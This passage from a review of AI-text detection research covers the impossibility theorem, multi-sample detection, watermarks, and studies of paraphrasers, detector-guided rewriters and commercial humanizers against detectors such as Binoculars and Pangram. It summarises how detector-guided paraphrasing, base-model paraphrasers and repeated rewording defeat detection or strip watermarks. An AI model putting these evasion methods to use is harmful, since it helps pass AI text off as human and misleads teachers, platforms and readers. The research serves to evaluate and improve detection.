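Krishna and colleagues argue that their defence "directly contradicts" the impossibility result. They conclude that the proof doesn't apply, because their search checks whether the provider's model produced a text, regardless of how human it sounds.

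They are right that the search can succeed where a detector that sees only the text would fail, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the store gives the detector extra information. Once the provider knows exactly which texts its model has written, the detector has to decide whether a submission came from that list or from a person. A person is extremely unlikely to write any long text on the list word for word, so TV is close to 1 and the theorem permits nearly perfect detection.

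In a later paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues make the related argument that models choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that this makes model text different in principle, but that no practical detector could find the difference without knowing the generator's starting value. A store of past outputs avoids that difficulty because the provider only has to look up the text.

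Paraphrasing weakens the advantage of searching stored outputs, since the reworded text is no longer among them. The detector has to accept near matches, which can include human texts. Each round of rewording moves the text further from its stored source, and a larger store makes it more likely that a human text will resemble an entry by chance. Searching stored outputs therefore works well for copied or lightly reworded text, but it doesn't guarantee detection after heavy rewording.

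### Can more text restore detection?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but argue that it understates how well detection can work when a detector can examine many samples from the same source. Their example is a social media account with a long history of posts, where each post may reveal very little but the small differences add up.

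For example, suppose a "human" coin lands heads 45% of the time and an "AI" coin 55%, a TV of 0.1. One flip gives an AUROC of 0.55. After 100 flips, the expected counts are 45 and 55 heads and the AUROC is about 0.92, but at a 1% false positive rate the test catches fewer than 40% of AI coins. After 400 flips, it catches about 95%.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², using the TV of a single sample. If a better model halves that TV, the detector needs about four times as many samples. Sentences within one document are not independent, because they share a topic and style. A second theorem shows that the more strongly they depend on each other, the more samples the detector needs.

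Their experiments support the general trend. As passages got longer, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detectors still did better on longer passages. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed normal distributions, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so some of the gain may come from how the researchers built the paired training data.

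Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student to write many essays for one assignment, and a person may edit some of an account's posts. The objection is strong for a single essay but weaker for spam networks and fake-review operations, which have to publish in bulk. Schnell finds no contradiction between the two theoretical results, because one describes what happens as human and AI writing become more alike, and the other describes how much evidence a detector needs to exploit the remaining difference. He adds that longer text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error shrinks to zero only under further assumptions about how the two kinds of writing differ.

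### Watermarks can keep TV high

A provider can also make its text easier to distinguish from human writing by adding a watermark, a pattern that people almost never produce by chance. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can keep TV high, which brings the theorem's limit close to 1. A provider could add one even if models came to write exactly like people, so the theorem doesn't rule out reliable detection of watermarked text.

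The theory does limit how well a watermark can work after another model has reworded the text. If the paraphraser's output is close to how people would reword the same passage, a watermark detector must either miss most of it or flag many human versions. DIPPER's output was not that close after one round. The watermark detector caught 57.2% of DIPPER's heaviest paraphrases of GPT2-XL text, which implies a TV from human writing of at least about 0.56. The detection rate of under 20% after five rounds doesn't prove that TV was low, since a different detector might have found traces that this one missed.

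## How well do newer detectors withstand rewriting by models and by people?

One pass of DIPPER no longer hides AI text from the better detectors. Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on texts from RAID, a public benchmark that pairs human and AI writing with altered versions of each text. Their sample had 1,440 human texts and 720 AI texts from eleven models. After DIPPER reworded the AI texts, all nine detectors caught fewer of them at a 1% false positive rate, yet AUROC rose for five of the nine. These are six of the results:

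| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |
| Average log probability | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |

Shill and Nandi's explanation is that DIPPER leaves a machine signature of its own and makes the scores of AI texts more uniform. The signature also appears when DIPPER rewords human writing. Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts after rewording, up from 1% before. Binoculars can detect DIPPER's wording because it tests for signs of machine writing in general, whereas DetectGPT tests for one particular model.

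AUROC and the detection rate can move in opposite directions because AUROC also depends on how the missed AI texts score. An AI text above the 1% false-positive threshold outscores nearly every human text. Binoculars' original AUROC of 0.854 implies that the 26% of AI texts it missed outscored only about 45% of human texts, slightly worse than chance. After DIPPER it missed 32%, but those texts outscored about 80% of human texts. Rewording pushed a few easily detected texts below the threshold and made the hardest ones look more like AI.

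Many of the texts that were hardest to detect came from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, but its AUROC for one base model, MPT, was 0.430. Paraphrasing probably gives such text the machine style it lacked.

RAID dates from 2024, so the exact rates may differ for newer models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar effect on ChatGPT text, which became easier to detect after a small chat model lightly reworded it.

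### Rewriters built to evade detection

Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER to test detectors, but they trained it to paraphrase without feedback from a detector. Other researchers have since designed rewriters to produce text that detectors classify as human. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) used a detector's scores to steer a paraphraser towards wording that the detector rates as human.

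In tests on eight detectors, including two watermark detectors, the best version of the attack cut detection by a reported average of 87.88% in relative terms. The average detection rate fell from about 47% to 8%. Five of the eight detectors had caught only 12% to 32% of the AI texts before the attack, so their rates had little room to fall. The result for MAGE, a trained detector that fell from 76.8% to 14.2%, is more telling.

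The attack also worked on detectors that were not used to guide it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn to recognize human writing in roughly the same way, so text that evades one tends to evade the others. However, none of the eight detectors was a commercial product.

Paraphrasing without a detector's guidance raised AUROC for two of the newer detectors, from 0.767 to 0.881 for RADAR and from 0.666 to 0.873 for Fast-DetectGPT. The abstract gives relative gains in detection of 8.57% and 15.03%, but these don't match the paper's results table, where RADAR rises from 12.4% to 14.0% and Fast-DetectGPT from 32.3% to 32.6%. Either way, the pattern resembles Shill and Nandi's, with plain rewording making AI text look more typical of AI but not much easier to catch at a strict threshold.

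In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested two leading commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on text that the base version of Llama 3 (8B) wrote to continue a human-written opening sentence. On average, GPTZero gave this text a 96.7% probability of being written by a human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the version trained as an assistant, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond largely to patterns that models pick up in assistant training, which is consistent with Binoculars' trouble with MPT.

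They then turned base models into paraphrasers with a small amount of training on human-written passages. Over repeated rounds of paraphrasing, both detectors increasingly classified the output as human-written, but its meaning drifted. Of the earlier methods they tried, only DIPPER had a real effect on these detectors, and their own method was clearly more effective when the two preserved meaning equally well. Their method failed on GPT-4.1-nano, a closed model that they could train only through OpenAI's service.

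A language model rated how much meaning survived, and its ratings were lenient. In one example, a news story mentions criticism of London's police in 2016. After ten rounds of paraphrasing, the year is 2018 and the officers "were filmed" building the sandcastle that caused the scandal, a detail missing from the original. The model still rated the paraphrase 9 out of 10.

### Commercial detectors against humanizers

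Several companies sell humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text to pass as human-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested one called StealthGPT on AI versions of 1,992 human passages, which ranged from restaurant reviews to novel excerpts. Four models each wrote a full set of these versions. Depending on the genre and the model, Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the humanized texts, Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

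The thresholds may make all three detectors look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use. For their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each genre that best separated the human and AI texts in the same collection. For restaurant reviews, that meant flagging anything that Pangram scored above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer who keeps the default setting could miss more AI text. The ranking also covers the detectors only as they were when tested. GPTZero has since reported catching over 90% of the output of every paraphrasing model it tested, though the company was evaluating its own product.

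In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version, Pangram 4, on seven benchmarks that contain both plain AI text and humanized or otherwise disguised versions. Its average detection rate fell from 99.7% on the plain text to 94.7% on the disguised versions, and it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of human texts. Its lowest detection rate was 78.5%, on a set of 200 humanized peer reviews. EditLens-3B, a strong detector that anyone can download, dropped from 95.7% to 53.1% on average and detected none of those 200 reviews.

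Pangram 4 did much better on StealthGPT's longer essays, catching 99.9% of those with 500 words or more but 84.9% of the shorter ones. It also caught 95.1% of AI-written student essays that DIPPER had reworded.

Pangram's results are probably due largely to its training data. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who all work for Pangram, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers, found that many existing detectors failed on their output, and trained a detector on humanized examples. They then trained a model to fool this detector and report that the detector held up. Pangram also gave credits to both Xu's and Rajendhran's groups, and one of the *IDEALENS* researchers is an author of Pangram 4's technical report. Xu and colleagues still reported unfavourable findings, so such support doesn't guarantee a good result.

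### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether rewriting works, but they tested different things:

| Rewriter | Detector | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER, one pass | Binoculars | 74% | 68% |
| Detector-guided paraphraser | Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Detector-guided paraphraser | MAGE | 76.8% | 14.2% |
| StealthGPT, 2025 test | GPTZero | 93–100% | 23–74% |
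| StealthGPT, 2025 test | Pangram | 98–100% | 95–100% |
| StealthGPT, 2026 test | EditLens-3B | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| StealthGPT, 2026 test | Pangram 4 | 99.8% | 94.2% |

The detector can matter as much as the rewriter. On the same StealthGPT essays, Pangram 4 caught nearly all and EditLens-3B almost none. But a detector that withstands commercial humanizers can still fail against an unfamiliar method, as Pangram did against paraphrasers built on base models. That test predates Pangram 4, and Rajendhran and colleagues didn't test those paraphrasers, so it's unclear whether the newer version fixes this weakness.

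How much humanized text a detector catches also depends partly on how many false accusations the company will accept. Pangram says that some of its internal models catch humanized text with near-perfect accuracy, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

A rewriter can evade detection more easily if it is free to change the content. Using an automatic count, Rajendhran and colleagues found that StealthGPT's essays kept only 43% of the points in the originals. In an example from Jabarian and Imas, a bill loses a vote in the North Dakota Senate, but in StealthGPT's version the outcome is "thanks to a recent court loss".

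Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, which a writer can change harmlessly, but 10 of the 11 tools still altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents. Each tool had only 20 relevant documents, so the individual rates are rough.

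The rewriting tools varied widely in how well they evaded detection. Seven commercial detectors gave one tool's output an average probability of 0.13 of being human-written, and another's 0.96. Tools that evaded detection better tended to preserve fewer details, but the link was too weak to be sure of. Two of the tools that were worst at evading detection altered details in about half of the documents, so customers can get inaccurate text that detectors still flag.

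Some AI text escapes detection without any rewriting. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, gave current models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed 10% to 18% of the results, although they caught nearly everything the models wrote from a simple request. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

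### Watermarks under paraphrase

A paraphraser's own machine style can help a general detector, but it doesn't help a watermark detector, which checks only for the hidden pattern. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, one ordinary paraphrase by Llama 3 cut detection of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark from 100% to 29.5%, and three rounds cut it to 15.5%. The texts were about 200 to 600 tokens long.

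A variant called Unigram did better, falling from 99.9% to 60.9% after one paraphrase and 42.4% after three. It uses the same green list for every token, so changing one word doesn't alter the list for the next. But someone who wants to forge or remove the watermark has only one list to work out.

Watermarks no longer have the clear lead over other detectors that Krishna and colleagues found in 2023. After one plain paraphrase, the MAGE detector caught 61.6% of AI texts, about as many as the Unigram watermark and twice as many as the original watermarking scheme. The watermarks still did better than MAGE on unaltered AI text, catching nearly all of it.

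Google uses a different watermark, SynthID, for text from its Gemini models. According to Google's developer documentation, the watermark survives mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

### Rewriting by people

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (June 2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on text that people had paraphrased by hand. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector needed 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The watermark was still detectable because people tend to keep fragments of the original wording, and the evidence from those fragments adds up over a long text.

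That is a far stricter threshold than the usual 1% false positive rate, which would lower the required z-score from about 4.3 to 2.3. Because the length needed grows with the square of the z-score, about 240 tokens might have been enough at the 1% rate. A long essay would easily be long enough, but a short answer or a social media post would not.

Rajendhran and colleagues tested detectors that don't use a watermark on a more extreme case of rewriting. They had GPT-5.6 write 50 short stories and reduced each to an outline. Seventeen computer science students and academics then wrote their own versions from the outlines, in person and without seeing the AI's text. Pangram 4 flagged all 50 of the AI's stories but only 4 of the 50 human versions. EditLens-3B flagged none of the human versions.

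The writers had kept about 94% of the outline, so most of the AI's plot survived, but not its wording, which is what these detectors examine. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that even the four flags came from names that AI models overuse in fiction, such as "Mara", which the writers had taken from the outlines. With only 50 stories, the true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

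An edited AI draft usually falls somewhere between the AI's text and a fresh story, since it keeps many of the draft's sentences. Rajendhran and colleagues left two existing collections of human-edited drafts out of this comparison for that reason. Their experiment therefore shows that rewriting the whole piece by hand defeats detection, but not how much editing is enough.

### When a model rewords human writing

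People also ask models to improve text they wrote themselves. Perrone and Romano's ARB benchmark includes human articles that models had rewritten. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged 91% to 94% of text that a model had written from scratch, but only 15% to 31% of the rewritten human articles.

Wang and colleagues found much the same with US government texts. They tested AI versions of 92 human passages, written in deliberately stereotypical AI prose. At a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars flagged only 5.4% of these versions, about as many as random guessing would. The original human passage appears to affect the probabilities Binoculars measures even when the style is plainly artificial.

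Pangram 4 flags rewritten human text much more often. In Rajendhran and colleagues' tests, it flagged 53% of ARB's rewritten human articles. On a set of student essays, it flagged 54.6% after a model had made only minor corrections and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them without changing the content. Pangram 4 reports how much of a text is AI-written, AI-assisted and human, and these rates depend partly on the researchers' decision to count each AI-assisted portion as half AI.

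Whether those flags are correct depends on whether the detector is meant to identify who chose the words or who supplied the ideas and arguments. By the first standard, the rewritten articles are largely AI text, and Binoculars misses most of them. By the second, they are human, and Pangram wrongly flags more than half. A student who used a model to correct the grammar of an original essay could reasonably call the flag a false accusation, while a teacher assessing the student's writing could reasonably call it correct.

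Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IDEALENS, to judge a text's ideas. It first reduces the text to an outline, which removes most of the wording. Across 12 collections of human writing that models had polished, rewritten or expanded, IDEALENS flagged 5.3% of texts on average, compared with 56.2% for Pangram 4. On the 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines, IDEALENS flagged 68% and Pangram 8%.

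The same disagreement became public in August 2026, when Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The paper's opinion editor defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IDEALENS also classified the ideas as AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is a model's prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece.
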